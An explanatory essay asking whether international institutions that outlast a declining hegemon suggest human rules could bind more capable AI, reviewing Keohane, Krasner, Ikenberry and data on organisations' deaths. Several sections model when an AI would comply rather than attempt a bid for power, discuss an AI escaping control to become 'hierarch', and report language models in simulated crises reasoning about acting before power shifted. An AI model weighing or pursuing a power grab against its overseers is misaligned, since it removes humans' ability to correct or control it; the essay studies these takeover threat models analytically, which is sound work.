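# Do international institutions that outlast a dominant power show that human rules could bind more capable AI?

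## What is the argument from lasting institutions?

International institutions are lasting sets of rules by which states deal with one another over trade, money, weapons and other matters that cross borders. The strongest state has often had the most influence over these rules, but which state is strongest changes over time. Britain led the world economy for much of the nineteenth century, and the United States did so after 1945. Some of a leading state's rules fell out of use after it lost its lead, while others lasted. Since the 1970s, scholars of international relations have tried to explain the difference.

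Their answers now bear on a question about AI as well. If AI systems become more capable than the people who build them, humans will be rule-makers who have lost the lead. The hopeful reading of that prospect is an argument by analogy:

1. A dominant party's rules have sometimes gone on binding other parties after those parties became stronger than it.
2. Humans are now the dominant party in relation to AI systems, and they make the rules for those systems, in laws, in contracts and in the policies of the companies that train them.
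3. AI systems may come to surpass humans, as rising states have surpassed the states that made the rules.
4. So human rules may go on binding AI systems after AI systems have surpassed humans.

The argument's usefulness depends on what "may" means in its conclusion. If it means only that the outcome is possible, one good precedent is enough, and the argument is sound but nearly useless. The argument can support planning only if whatever kept rules in force among states also operates between humans and AI systems.

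The historical premise also claims more than the best-known related scholarly argument. In *After Hegemony* (1984), the political scientist Robert Keohane argued that states find it easier to maintain a set of rules than to create one, so rules need not decay when their maker's power does. American dominance had declined since the 1950s, and he thought neither the Europeans nor the Japanese were likely to take America's place. He therefore asked whether several states, none of them dominant, could keep up the rules that a dominant one had left behind. For the argument about AI to work, the rules would have to bind a new party that is itself dominant, which is harder.

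### The terms

A *hegemon* is a state strong enough to make the main rules of international relations and ensure they are mostly followed. Keohane names Britain after 1815 and the United States after 1945 as the two main modern examples. Writers on AI sometimes use the word differently. *Will there be an AI hegemon?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies it to a single AI company that gains power faster than the actors it threatens can organise against it.

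An *institution* is a lasting set of rules that shapes what parties expect of one another, with or without an organisation to run it. *International Institutions* (Keohane, 1988) defines institutions similarly, as connected and persistent rules, formal or informal, that assign roles, limit what parties do and shape their expectations. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the 1947 treaty under which states negotiated lower tariffs, is an institution. So is the British constitution, most of which nobody has written down in one place.

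A *regime* is the set of principles, rules and procedures that governs one area of international affairs. This shortens the definition that Krasner (1982) made standard in *Structural causes and regime consequences*. The nuclear non-proliferation regime, for example, rests on the principle that the spread of nuclear weapons is dangerous.

A *hegemonic transition* is the passage of the leading position from one state to another, as from Britain to the United States, or its loss without a successor. Contests for the leading position have often been violent. The Belfer Center's *Thucydides's Trap Case File* lists sixteen cases in the past five hundred years in which a rising power threatened to displace a ruling one, and twelve of them ended in war. (Not every ruling power on that list was a hegemon in the sense above, and the proportion depends on which rivalries one admits.)

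The argument from lasting institutions depends on the fact that power can shift without the rules changing. In *Understanding change in times of crises*, He, Wivel and colleagues (2026) call a large shift in power among states a "systemic" transition and a substantial change in the rules an "institutional" one. Their example is the International Monetary Fund, which lends to states in financial trouble. In their view, it would be an institutional transition if China took over the Fund's leadership and began to lend without conditions, but a change in members' voting shares would not amount to one.

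### Who stands for whom

In the main version of the analogy, humans are the declining party and AI systems are the rising one. The decline is relative, so humans could grow richer and healthier every year and still decline if AI systems gained capability faster.

Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, models bargaining between a human population and an AI population. The AI population is all the AI systems in use at a given time, including copies and variants. Treating them as one party is a simplification, since there are many systems and their makers compete. Mohseni makes no claim about what goes on inside these systems. He assumes only that they act as if they pursued goals, and that those goals can differ from the ones their developers intended.

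*Alignment* is the degree to which an AI system's goals match what humans want. With perfect alignment, there would be no conflict for rules to restrain. If an AI stays a tool with no goals of its own, then on Mohseni's account the other party is the people who control it, and the analogy is again between groups of humans. Lasting institutions matter for the cases in between, where AI systems have their own goals that humans only partly share.

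Some scholars of international relations already use the language of rank among states to describe AI. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) note that a state with a decisive lead in AI could turn the present anarchy of states, in which nobody stands above them, into a hierarchy. They add that an AI that escaped human control might itself become the "hierarch". That situation would test the argument's conclusion that human rules could bind more capable AI.

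The analogy can also be applied to the present, when humans are still the stronger side and can decide whether to accept limits on their own conduct towards AI systems. They might, for instance, allow AI systems to make contracts and hold property. Humans would then resemble the United States in 1945 as the political scientist John Ikenberry describes it, a dominant state that accepted restraints so that others would accept its order. This case is connected to the later one, in which AI systems are the stronger side, because the limits humans accept now would be among the rules in force when that happened. But the present case raises a policy question, whether self-restraint is worth what the strong give up, while the later case requires a forecast of what the strong will do once they are no longer human.

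### Survives, constrains, protects

Saying that an institution "lasted" can mean at least three things, and the optimistic argument is easy to overrate if they are confused. A rule *survives* a shift in power if it still exists afterwards. It *constrains* the stronger party if that party acts differently because of it. It *protects* the weaker party if that party still gets what the rule was meant to secure.

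The Roman consulship shows that an institution can survive long after it stops serving its purpose. Under the Republic, two consuls shared the highest office for a single year, which guarded against one-man rule. Augustus made himself sole ruler in 27 BC, but Romans went on naming consuls until AD 541, more than five centuries later, while emperors governed.

In *Theories of international regimes*, Hasenclever, Mayer and Rittberger draw a related distinction between a regime's robustness, which is its staying power when circumstances change, and its effectiveness, which is whether members keep the rules and whether the regime achieves its purposes. They insist that neither can be inferred from the other. Members might rewrite the rules at every shift of power and fully comply with each new version, in which case the regime would be effective but not robust. This possibility complicates the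 question about AI, because AI systems that obeyed rules they had rewritten themselves would look law-abiding.

Hasenclever and colleagues report that the purpose scholars of regimes discuss most is helping states cooperate. Protecting the weaker party is a different standard, and cooperation can fall far short of it. Keohane points out that rich countries can work together to extract resources from poor ones.

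Mohseni makes the same point more precisely. He compares how well off humans were before AI with how well off they would be if bargaining with AI broke down. A bargain guarantees each side only what it would get from a breakdown. If a breakdown would leave humans with half of what they had before AI, they have reason to sign a deal that leaves them with slightly more than half. Such a deal could constrain both sides indefinitely and still leave humans much worse off than if they had never built the AI. Whether it protects humans depends on what one thinks it was for, and most people who hope that human rules will outlast human superiority presumably hope for more than this.

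### What hangs on the argument

One ground for optimism about advanced AI is that seizing power would cost an AI more than compliance does. An attempt might fail, and failure might mean shutdown or retraining. Compliance meanwhile brings resources, trade and permission to go on operating. Suppose an AI weighs its options by their expected value. Let $p$ be the chance that a bid for power succeeds, $V$ the value to the AI of success, $F$ the value of failure and $C$ the value of staying within the rules. Then the AI complies as long as

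$$C > pV + (1-p)F.$$

As an invented example, suppose success is worth 100 to the AI, failure 0 and compliance 60. The AI then complies while its chance of success, $p$, is below 60 per cent. At a 95 per cent chance, compliance would have to be worth more than 95. The penalty for failure does much to restrain a weak AI, but it matters less as $p$ approaches one. This reason for optimism is therefore strongest for the AI systems that humans have least reason to fear.

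Dependence can take over some of the work. An AI that needs human labour, power stations and chip factories loses something by pushing humans aside even if it is sure to win, and this lowers $V$. Mohseni works out how far dependence can carry the weight, on the assumption that the AI does not care about humans at all. Let $\theta$ be the fraction of its full output that the AI would keep without human help. A division of resources that leaves both sides better off than they would be without each other exists if and only if

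$$\theta < 1 - \max(\bar{x}, x_h),$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the share of resources that sustains human labour and infrastructure, and $x_h$ is the share humans need in order to be as well off as before AI. Raw capability does not appear in this condition. In the model's worked form, if AI has made resources in human hands four times as productive, $x_h$ is a quarter. Provided that $\bar{x}$ is no larger, trade can keep humans above their old level while the AI would lose more than a quarter of its output without them.

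Once the AI is fully independent ($\theta = 1$), trade alone is no longer enough. With the same numbers, humans would have to be able to destroy more than a quarter of what the AI could produce. As the AI's output grows, the same damage becomes a smaller fraction of it, so this leverage declines too. Mohseni assumes, rather than derives, that independence rises with capability. If new tasks for humans kept appearing, the AI might never become fully independent.

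One reply does not rely on human leverage. Barnett, whom Mohseni cites, argued in 2024 that an AI with no need of humans also has less reason to harm them. $V$ may then be hardly larger than $C$, since an AI that already gets most of what it wants within the rules would gain little by breaking them. The reply is a good one for AI systems with modest wants, but it fails for an AI with insatiable goals, which would always value more energy or computing power. Nobody knows which kind developers will build.

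Lasting institutions may point to a third reason for more capable AI to keep to human rules, besides fear of failure and dependence on humans. The history adds to the calculation above only if rules among states held after the weaker party could no longer punish a breach or withhold something essential. They might have held because the stronger party had its own uses for a settled order, or because other strong parties would resist a breach. If so, $C$ might stay high and $p$ might stay low well after humans had lost control of both. In the case of AI, the resistance could come from other AI systems that relied on the same rules.

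### How much of this is already in print

Writers on AI have worked on related parts of the problem. Mohseni's review of earlier work covers bargaining, trade, property and law. The philosopher Simon Goldstein argues that bargains between humans and AI are unusually likely to fail because one side will later be able to break them. The economist Robin Hanson places his hopes in a law that all parties accept.

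Theories of rising and declining states have also reached AI research, though AI mostly plays a different role there than in this argument. *An Exploration of AI and Power Transition Theory*, a preprint from August 2026, treats AI as a factor in the rivalry between the United States and China, and predicts that it will spread power from states to companies and non-governmental organisations. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), language models played rising and declining states in simulated nuclear crises. In every game built on a power transition, they reasoned about acting before the balance shifted. This result is weaker evidence than it seems because the models were partly repeating what the experiment had told them. One model, playing the rising state, cited the scenario's statement that the opportunity might not come again.

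Rendall and colleagues write that their field has concentrated overwhelmingly on "narrow" AI, systems confined to particular domains. Few authors seem to have worked out in detail the argument that compares humanity to a hegemon losing its lead and asks what happened to such hegemons' rules. Its premises have therefore received less criticism than those of the older arguments from bargaining and property.

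## Why would rules outlast the power that made them?

According to *hegemonic stability theory*, which scholars developed in the 1970s, an open and orderly world economy needs one dominant state to maintain it, and the rules decay as that state declines. If the theory holds generally, human rules are unlikely to last once AI systems have overtaken humans.

In *The World in Depression* (1973), the economist Charles Kindleberger blamed the depth of the 1930s slump on the lack of a leader. He argued that a stable world economy needs someone to buy goods that nobody else wants, keep lending in bad times and rescue banks in a panic. Every trading state benefits from these services whether or not it helps pay for them, so small states leave the work to others. Suppose the services cost 30 a year and bring benefits of 100, which states enjoy in proportion to the size of their economies. A state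 with 40 per cent of the world economy gains 40, so it will pay the whole bill alone if it has to. If its share falls to 20 per cent, paying alone would cost it more than it gained. The services then stop unless another state has grown large enough to take over or several states agree to split the bill.

Krasner and Robert Gilpin described a more self-interested hegemon than Kindleberger did. In *State Power and the Structure of International Trade* (1976), Krasner argued that a hegemon favours open trade because it gains from it, and that it uses its wealth and military strength to get other states to take part. Gilpin's *War and Change in World Politics* (1981) describes a cycle. The dominant state makes rules that suit it, but upholding them becomes more expensive while other states catch up. Eventually a rising state finds that it would gain more from changing the rules than it would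 lose in the attempt, and in the past a great war has usually decided the outcome. So in Kindleberger's account rules decay because nobody has the means to maintain them, whereas in Gilpin's a challenger overturns them. A more capable AI would pose the problem Gilpin describes, since it would presumably have the means to maintain human rules if it wanted to.

The theory only partly fits the record. Krasner compared the distribution of power with the openness of trade in six periods between 1820 and the 1970s, and found a good match in three. In two of the others, 1900 to 1913 and the years after 1960, trade stayed open even though the leading state's relative power was declining.

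Krasner explained the mismatch by lags. Governments rarely reconsider their whole trade policy, and the groups that prosper under an old policy defend it, so it usually takes a crisis to change course. His later essay *Regimes and the Limits of Realism* (1982) compares power and rules to two tectonic plates. The plates fit together when a regime is new, but then they move at different speeds. Habit and uncertainty about the alternatives hold the rules in place while the strain builds, and an earthquake may follow. On this view, rules can outlast their maker's power for decades, but that doesn't guarantee they will last much longer.

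Keohane (1982), in *The Demand for International Regimes*, argued that hegemonic stability theory did not explain why regimes lag behind changes in power, why some institutions outlast others in the same field, or why regimes were so much more extensive in the late twentieth century than when Britain was dominant. He thought the theory covered only the supply of regimes, which a dominant state makes easier, and left out the demand for them.

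### What a regime does for its members

Keohane developed his account of that demand in *After Hegemony*. He accepted his realist opponents' assumption that governments are rational and selfish, and tried to show that such governments would still maintain a regime without a hegemon.

Keohane began with an argument by the economist Ronald Coase. Suppose soot from a paint factory dirties the washing at a laundry next door. The factory could stop the soot for \$10,000, while the laundry would have to spend \$20,000 to dry its washing indoors. Even if the factory has a right to pollute, the laundry can offer it, say, \$15,000 to stop, and both will be better off without a government ordering the clean-up. But Coase's result requires clear legal rights, full information and costless bargaining, and Keohane pointed out that world politics offers none of these. States therefore miss deals that would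 benefit all of them. A regime goes a small way towards meeting these conditions, in several ways.

Regimes give governments information about one another. A government that cannot judge whether another will keep its word will offer less in return for a promise, just as a buyer who cannot tell a sound used car from a bad one will not pay the full price of a sound one. Regimes set standards against which governments can measure one another's conduct, and their secretariats circulate information to all members. The officials who run regimes also get to know their foreign counterparts, and may even see one another's confidential papers. Much of this knowledge builds up only with time, so an old regime has an advantage over any new one.

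Regimes also make each further agreement easier to reach. When members of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) negotiated a tariff, they already had a meeting place, and they did not have to renegotiate whether one member could discriminate against another. Because a regime groups related issues, a government can more easily concede on one issue in return for help on another.

This grouping gives governments more to lose by breaking a rule. Keohane imagines a government whose manufacturers of nuts and bolts want protection from imports. If nothing else were at stake, an import quota might be worth having. But the quota would violate GATT, and other members might respond by closing their markets to the country's semiconductors. A government can therefore have a selfish reason to obey a rule even when, on that issue alone, it would gain by breaking it.

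Retaliation was nevertheless rare. By 1984, GATT members had invoked the formal provisions for it only once, and to little effect. Punishing an offender also harms the state that does it, so each victim would rather leave it to another. Keohane put more weight on reputation, because the offender alone bears the loss and finds later agreements harder to get. He added in a footnote, following the law professor Philip Heymann, that reputation deters only if breaches are visible and the others can still retaliate effectively. A power that is losing its lead cannot assume that effective retaliation will remain possible. With more capable AI systems, humans might not be able to count on either seeing breaches or retaliating effectively.

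### The repeated game

A regime also turns a single encounter into one of many. Game theorists model the difference with the *prisoner's dilemma*. Suppose two states can each keep or break a trade agreement. If both keep it, each gets 3, and if both break it, each gets 1. If only one breaks it, that state gets 5 and the other gets 0. In a single round, a state does better by breaking the agreement whatever the other does, because it gets 5 instead of 3 if the other keeps it and 1 instead of 0 if the other breaks it. Both states therefore break the agreement and get 1 each, although both could have had 3.

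Now suppose the game may continue, and each state values a gain in the next round at a fraction $w$ of the same gain now. This fraction depends on both the state's patience and the chance of another round. If a state values next year's gains at 90 per cent of this year's and sees an 80 per cent chance that the dealings will continue, its $w$ is $0.9 \times 0.8 = 0.72$.

Let each state keep the agreement until the other breaks it, and then break it for ever. A state that always complies gets $3 + 3w + 3w^2 + \dots$, which adds up to $3/(1-w)$. A state that cheats gets 5 at once and 1 in every later round. Compliance is at least as good if

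$$\frac{3}{1-w} \geq 5 + \frac{w}{1-w}.$$

Multiplying both sides by $1-w$ gives $3 \geq 5 - 4w$, so $w \geq 0.5$. Selfish states can sustain the agreement if they give the next round at least half the weight of the present one.

Players need more patience when the punishment is milder. Under tit for tat, which did well in the political scientist Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments, a player copies the other side's last move. The other side can therefore break the agreement in one round and keep it in the next, earning 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on. To make this unprofitable, $w$ must be at least two thirds.

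The condition also shows where power comes in. If a breakdown gives a state $P$ per round instead of 1, the required weight becomes

$$w \geq \frac{5-3}{5-P}.$$

If a rising state becomes able to get 2.5 from a breakdown, it will comply only if $w$ is at least 0.8. Once a breakdown gives it 3, as much as cooperation does, it will break the agreement even if it cares about the future almost as much as the present. The weaker state's threshold for complying has not changed, so it would still comply. Repetition can therefore replace a hegemon's enforcement only among parties that would all suffer from a breakdown.

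### Why keeping a regime is easier than founding one

The argument so far explains why states would want a regime, but not why an old regime would survive conditions in which nobody would create it. Keohane's answer depends on how hard it is to create one.

Suppose a regime costs a state 100 to found and then yields it 6 a year after running costs, indefinitely. If the state discounts the future at 10 per cent a year, those benefits are worth 6 divided by 0.10, or 60, today, so the state would lose by founding the regime. But if the regime already exists, the 100 has been spent and cannot be recovered. Each member now compares 6 a year with what it would get without the regime, and if that is nothing, it gains by staying.

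A hegemon may explain how such a regime came to exist. Suppose the regime cost its founder 100 to create and yielded 12 a year while the founder dominated world trade. Those yearly benefits were then worth 120 in total, so the regime was worth creating. Later the founder's trade shrinks and the yield falls to 6 a year, worth 60 in total. The founder would not create the regime today, but it has no reason to abolish it while it still yields a benefit.

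A member will leave once it can get more than 6 a year outside. If it can earn 7 alone or in an existing rival, it should leave. If it must first build the rival, at a cost of another 100, the rival has to yield more than 16 a year, because at a 10 per cent discount rate, spending 100 now is equivalent to paying 10 a year for ever. A very strong member may find that cost small, or may have other reasons to bear it, as when members of the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank set up their own lenders. Sunk costs keep a member from leaving only while it has no better alternative, and a rising party's alternatives tend to improve.

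The example also assumes that the yield of 6 a year will outlast the hegemon's lead. If the hegemon has been paying most of the running costs, Kindleberger's problem comes back, because somebody else has to pay or the yield falls below zero. Keohane replied that the rich market economies were few enough to watch one another and share the burden. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), their main forum, then had 24 members, and only seven leaders attended the economic summits.

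His evidence from the 1970s was mixed. The United States respected limits on its freedom of action under the post-war monetary rules for some years, then broke those rules on its own in August 1971. Trade rules weakened too, but trade did not collapse, and the volume of industrial countries' exports fell only in the recessions of 1975 and 1982–83. Much of the new protectionism took the form of "voluntary" limits that exporting countries accepted under pressure, which bypassed GATT's restrictions without violating its explicit prohibitions. The rules still constrained the governments that went to such trouble to get round them, but they protected exporters less than they were supposed to.

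### The objection from relative gains

Realists replied that Keohane had given states the wrong motive. In *Anarchy and the Limits of Cooperation* (1988), Joseph Grieco argued that a state asks who will gain more from a deal as well as whether it will gain, since today's partner may be tomorrow's enemy. He wrote a state's utility as

$$U = V - k(W - V),$$

where $V$ is its own gain, $W$ is its partner's gain and $k$ is how much it minds falling behind. Suppose that an agreement is worth 3 to one state and 6 to another. If $k$ is 1, the first state's utility is zero, and it has no reason to sign. If $k$ is any larger, it would prefer both sides to go without.

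Keohane had already conceded in 1984 that governments which care about status may refuse a profitable deal because it helps others more. In *The Promise of Institutionalist Theory* (1995), he and Lisa Martin argued that this worry is strongest when there are only two important parties, or when a small advantage could make an attack succeed. When there are many states, one that refuses a deal to hold back a single partner falls behind all the others that accept. Institutions can also help spread the gains more evenly over time.

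This answer is fair for trade among a dozen rich allies. It is weaker when a leader and a challenger compete, as often happens in a hegemonic transition, because there may be only two parties that matter and the gains help decide which will dominate. The objection would also apply if humans and AI systems faced each other as two blocs, although competition among AI systems would weaken the objection.

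In *After Hegemony Cooperation is Still Possible*, Keohane (2016) recalled that his main claim in 1984 was only that cooperation could persist after American dominance ended, when others expected a new era of conflict. He had also argued that the United States had already lost its hegemonic position. Susan Strange disputed this in *The Persistent Myth of Lost Hegemony* (1987), arguing that the United States still had enormous power over finance, production and security. If she was right, the survival of the post-war regimes into the 1980s is little evidence of how rules fare without a hegemon, because the hegemon was still there.

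### How often organisations die

Counting how many organisations have ended gives a broader test than a single case. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni (2018), in *Death of international organizations*, traced 561 intergovernmental organisations founded between 1815 and 2005. Each had at least three member states, a permanent headquarters or secretariat, and regular meetings and budgets. She excluded bodies created by other organisations. By 2015, 218 of them (39 per cent) had ceased to exist. Those 218 had lasted 23 years on average, and about half had ended within two decades of their founding.

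These figures are weaker evidence than they appear against Keohane's claim that regimes tend to evolve rather than die. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni counted an organisation as dead even if a substantially different one had replaced it, as the United Nations replaced the League of Nations. Successors took over from 61 of the dead organisations, and another 40 merged with other organisations or were absorbed by them. Without these, the proportion of deaths falls to about a fifth, which is a better guide to how often governments gave up on cooperation altogether. The higher figure does count against the idea that states keep old arrangements because new ones are hard to set up, since governments have repeatedly started again.

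Organisations died in waves, with 25 per cent of existing ones dying in the 1930s and 29 per cent in the 1940s. The share was 5 per cent in the 1980s and rose to 18 per cent in the 1990s, after the Cold War ended. *What Kills International Organizations?* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, 2021), a later study with data up to 2016, identifies outside shocks as a leading cause of death. This pattern resembles Krasner's earthquakes, with long quiet periods followed by many breaks at once.

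Eilstrup-Sangiovanni found that international organisations were most likely to die in their first three decades, and that the risk levelled off at around fifty years. This fits Keohane's theory better than the view that old rules survive only because change is slow. If that view were right, strain should build up and older organisations should die more often. Older organisations may survive because they are more useful to their members, as Keohane's theory implies, or the fragile ones may simply die young. Among organisations that faced the First World War, however, age made no difference to survival.

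An organisation's function made more difference to its survival. The First World War ended two of the 19 technical bodies that existed in 1914, six of the ten economic ones and both security ones. Over the full two centuries, Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's statistical model estimates that technical and scientific organisations had a risk of death about 40 per cent lower than economic organisations. Security organisations had a risk almost 80 per cent higher than economic ones, counting successions and mergers as survival. The long-lived technical bodies include the International Telecommunication Union (1865) and the Universal Postal Union (1874). Their rules serve strong and weak members alike, and a member gains little by breaking them. The rules that people would most want a stronger party to keep are more like security agreements, which have a poorer survival record.

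Larger organisations also lived longer, but Eilstrup-Sangiovanni warns that this may be because successful organisations attract more members. She also finds that regional organisations die more often than global ones, but this large difference mostly disappears if successions are not counted as deaths.

An institution's survival reveals little about whom it serves. International commissions governed shipping on the Danube and the Rhine, and both continued after the First World War. But the victors expelled Russia, Austria, Germany and Turkey from the Danube Commission. They also moved the Rhine Commission's headquarters from Mannheim to Strasbourg and brought in Britain and Italy. The commissions survived because the new balance of power had changed their membership, and the rules no longer protected the losers' membership.

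Dijkstra and Debre (2022), in *The Death of Major International Organizations*, found that major organisations die at considerably lower rates than others, with 21 such deaths since 1815. *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?*, a study of departures from 1815 to 2014, reports that an organisation's risk of death rises when several members leave. But the departure of a region's dominant state can prompt reform and leave the organisation stronger, which goes against the simplest form of hegemonic stability theory. This evidence concerns regional powers that left, however, and a rising party might prefer to stay and rewrite the rules.

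None of these counts directly tests whether rules outlast a hegemon, because many of the organisations never had one. For example, the end of the Union of Banana Exporting Countries in 1996 is little evidence of what happens to a dominant power's rules.

### Organisations that exist but do little

An organisation can also survive without doing much. Gray (2018), in *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, examined economic organisations from 1950 onwards that had a physical secretariat and staff. She classed an organisation as alive if it met at least once a year and made some progress towards its stated goals. A "zombie" kept its offices open and met from time to time, but made little progress. A dead organisation held no meetings and showed no other activity. About 52 per cent were alive, 38 per cent were zombies and 10 per cent were dead.

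If we counted only whether institutions still exist, around 90 per cent would have survived, but more than two fifths of those survivors would be zombies. The Arab Maghreb Union, a trade agreement among North African states founded in 1988, stopped meeting in 1994 after Libya refused its turn in the presidency, and did not hold another full meeting until 2012. One widely used dataset recorded it as existing throughout, so a researcher relying on that dataset would have credited it with eighteen years of cooperation that did not happen.

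Gray traces these differences largely to staff. Organisations compete for able officials, and she finds that those which attract them and let them act without constant approval from member states are more likely to stay active. This fits Keohane's emphasis on information and contacts among officials, but it also qualifies his theory, since a regime provides those benefits only if its staff are competent. The difficulty of creating an organisation may keep it formally in existence after it has stopped providing them.

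Some organisations last by changing their purpose. The Economic Community of West African States began in 1975 as a plan for economic integration but made little progress on trade. In 1990 it turned to security, and it came to run a peacekeeping system that, according to Gray, is widely regarded as Africa's most effective. Its survival was a success, but it didn't give members the freer trade some had joined for.

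Gray (2026), in *Operationalizing Institutional Vitality*, argues that a dormant organisation preserves legal authority, institutional memory and a means of coordination at low cost, and that governments can revive it when political conditions allow. The United States set up the Organisation for European Economic Co-operation in 1948 to coordinate aid under the Marshall Plan, its programme for rebuilding Europe. When the aid ended, the organisation lost its central purpose and its output dwindled, but its members kept meeting, and in 1961 they turned it into the OECD. Members can likewise bring a dormant rule back into force if they still want it, but until they do, the stronger party can ignore it.

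## Why would a dominant state bind itself?

Keohane's theory explains why states might maintain an existing regime, but not why a state with overwhelming power would accept rules that limit its own conduct when it could tell weaker states what to do. John Ikenberry's *After Victory* (2001), a study of what the winners of great wars did with their power, offers an influential answer. Its central idea is *institutional binding*, in which a strong state accepts limits on its own freedom of action and other states accept its order in return.

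A great war suddenly gives its winner far more power, and Ikenberry thinks the winner then has three options. It can dominate, using its strength to prevail in every dispute. It can abandon the other states. Or it can try to turn its temporary advantage into a lasting order that other states support, which requires convincing them that it will neither dominate nor abandon them.

The winner also expects its lead to shrink as other countries recover. If it used its full strength in every quarrel, it would do well for a while, but it would have to keep spending on threats and rewards, and other states would have reason to combine against it. So it agrees to exercise its power through common rules and procedures. Weaker states get some protection now, and in exchange they commit to the order and give up the chance to hold out for better terms once the winner has declined. If the rules last, the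 winner keeps part of its advantage as it declines.

Ikenberry compares such an order to a constitution. A party that wins an election can govern, but it can't abolish the next election, so the losers can safely accept defeat. By his account, though, the United States tried after 1945 to lock other states into institutions while leaving itself as free as possible.

Ikenberry also disagreed with Keohane on two points. Keohane thought institutions mattered most after hegemony, but Ikenberry thought they also mattered at its beginning, as a means of political control. And while Keohane worried about cheating, Ikenberry believed the rich democracies had become so closely tied that serious cheating either could not happen or would do little harm.

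### How binding is supposed to work

A strong state's promise of restraint is worth little if the state can withdraw it at will, so Ikenberry's theory depends on arrangements that make withdrawal difficult.

Some international institutions give weaker states a voice. Regular meetings and shared committees let a government object before its stronger partner has decided. The openness of American politics also helps, because Congress argues about foreign policy in public and foreign governments can lobby it. Allies can often see a policy change coming and try to prevent it. Deudney and Ikenberry (1999), in *The Nature and Sources of Liberal International Order*, called American hegemony "penetrated", meaning that other countries had access to American decision-making and a share in it.

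Alliances can also bind their members through joint military commands. States that plan their defence together learn a good deal about one another's forces and would find it hard to prepare secretly for war with each other. When West Germany rearmed in the 1950s, it put its combat forces under NATO command, so its neighbours had less reason to fear those forces.

Finally, an arrangement may become harder to leave the longer it lasts, an effect Ikenberry calls increasing returns. Firms build factories to serve markets in partner countries, armies buy equipment that works with their allies', and officials make careers out of running the system. The difficulty of replacing a regime, which Keohane relied on in his argument, therefore keeps growing, but it will keep a rising state in the regime only if it grows faster than that state's resources.

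### Four settlements compared

Ikenberry expects binding to go furthest when the winner is much stronger than everyone else and the states involved are democracies. A very strong winner has more to offer in exchange for agreement and can more easily give up short-term gains, while its weaker partners have more to fear and so more reason to sign. He argues that democracies can make commitments that other states believe. He tests these expectations on the settlements of 1815, 1919 and 1945, and on the years after the Cold War.

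After Napoleon's defeat in 1815, Britain tried to tie the great powers together. It accepted some restraint in return for what the historian Alex Roland, in a review of Ikenberry's book, calls permanent diplomacy by conference. But the powers could not agree on a general guarantee of one another's security. Ikenberry argues that this was because non-democratic governments could not bind themselves credibly. Russia's policy, for instance, depended on the personal and rather eccentric views of Tsar Alexander I.

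In 1919 the main Western victors were democracies, President Woodrow Wilson proposed a League of Nations, and European leaders wanted an American commitment to their security. Ikenberry thinks a bargain was within reach and blames its failure on Wilson's stubborn ideas about law, poor use of American power and missed opportunities. The comparison is weak here, because if one man's stubbornness can explain why a predicted bargain failed, it is hard to say what failure would count against the theory.

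The case of 1945 fits much better. The United States was far more dominant than it had been in 1919, or than Britain had been in 1815, and European governments were eager for commitments. Between 1944 and 1951, Washington led the creation of the International Monetary Fund, the World Bank, the United Nations and NATO, and signed a security treaty with Japan. But Roland notes that Ikenberry describes two post-war orders. Washington dealt with the Soviet bloc through ordinary power politics and built its binding institutions with Western Europe and Japan. A shared enemy might have held those allies together even without the institutions.

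*Institutions, Strategic Restraint, and the Persistence of American Postwar Order* (Ikenberry 1998) argues that realists were wrong to expect America's alliances to weaken once the Soviet threat was gone. In the 1990s NATO survived, and Japan and Germany did not set out to balance American power. This is good evidence that something besides that threat held the order together. But the weaker states were staying with a leader that had become even stronger, so their behaviour could not show whether the rules would protect that leader in decline.

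The Soviet Union was in decline, and Ikenberry argues that its leaders accepted a united Germany inside NATO partly because the West's institutions made Western states less likely to exploit Soviet weakness. By 1999 NATO had admitted three of Moscow's former allies. People still dispute whether that was exploitation, but it gives weaker parties little reason to trust a stronger party's institutions.

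### What the trade requires

Whether a hegemon should bind itself depends on what it gives up now, what it gains later, and how much it values later gains. Suppose an unbound hegemon gets 10 now and 2 later, after it has declined, while a bound one gets 7 now and 6 later. If it values later gains at 0.9 of present ones, staying unbound is worth $10 + 0.9 \times 2 = 11.8$ and binding is worth $7 + 0.9 \times 6 = 12.4$, so the hegemon should give up 3 now to get 4 more later.

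But it will get the 6 only if other states still keep the rules when it can no longer make them do so. Let $q$ be the probability that they will. If they don't, suppose that the old hegemon gets 2, as though it had never bound itself. Binding is then worthwhile if

$$7 + 0.9\,[6q + 2(1-q)] \geq 11.8,$$

which gives $q \geq 5/6$, or about 0.83. A hegemon that put the chance at 70 per cent would do better to take its 10 while it could. If restraint also left it less able to look after itself, so that it got 1 instead of 2 when the rules failed, it would need a probability of about 0.87.

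The bargain therefore depends on the persistence it is meant to explain. Restraint may help explain why other states accept an order, but the hegemon has reason to show restraint only if it already expects the order to outlast its power. That expectation needs some other basis, such as the benefits Keohane described or the growing losses from leaving. Similarly, humans would have this reason to show restraint towards AI systems that might overtake them only if they already expected the order to outlast human dominance.

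The other states' incentives show why the probability may be low. Suppose they get 2 now and 8 later without a deal, and 5 in each period with one. If the later period is again weighted at 0.9, the deal is worth 9.5 to them and no deal is worth 9.2, so they sign. (Both sides can gain because the deal raises the later total from 10 to 11, perhaps by preventing quarrels that would hurt everyone.) But by the later period, they have already benefited from the hegemon's restraint. They now compare 5 with 8, and they will break the rules unless the consequences would take away at least 3.

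### Do institutions limit a hegemon at all?

The example assumes that the hegemon holds back in the first period. Schweller (2001), in *The Problem of International Order Revisited*, praised Ikenberry's book but doubted this. He argued that institutions do not limit a hegemon, because an institution controlled by a strong state can bind weak states only as the strong state's tool, and one that is independent of strong states has no means of binding them.

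Schweller explained the calm of the 1990s differently. He argued that other democracies shared the United States' goals and did not expect it to attack them, so they did not unite against it. In his view, their institutions lasted because relations were peaceful, and Ikenberry had mistaken an effect of that peace for its cause.

Jervis, Nau and Schweller (2002) continued the argument in an exchange of letters, *Institutionalized Disagreement*. Henry Nau pointed out that Ikenberry's own variables, the gap in power and the presence of democracies, seemed to explain most of what happened, leaving little for institutions to explain. But he also thought Schweller could not easily appeal to America's good intentions, because realists expect great powers to expand when they can. Schweller replied that the United States had expanded its influence. It had hurried to enlarge NATO and had sent troops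 to Haiti, Somalia, the Persian Gulf and the Balkans, which did not look to him like the record of a hegemon bound by institutions.

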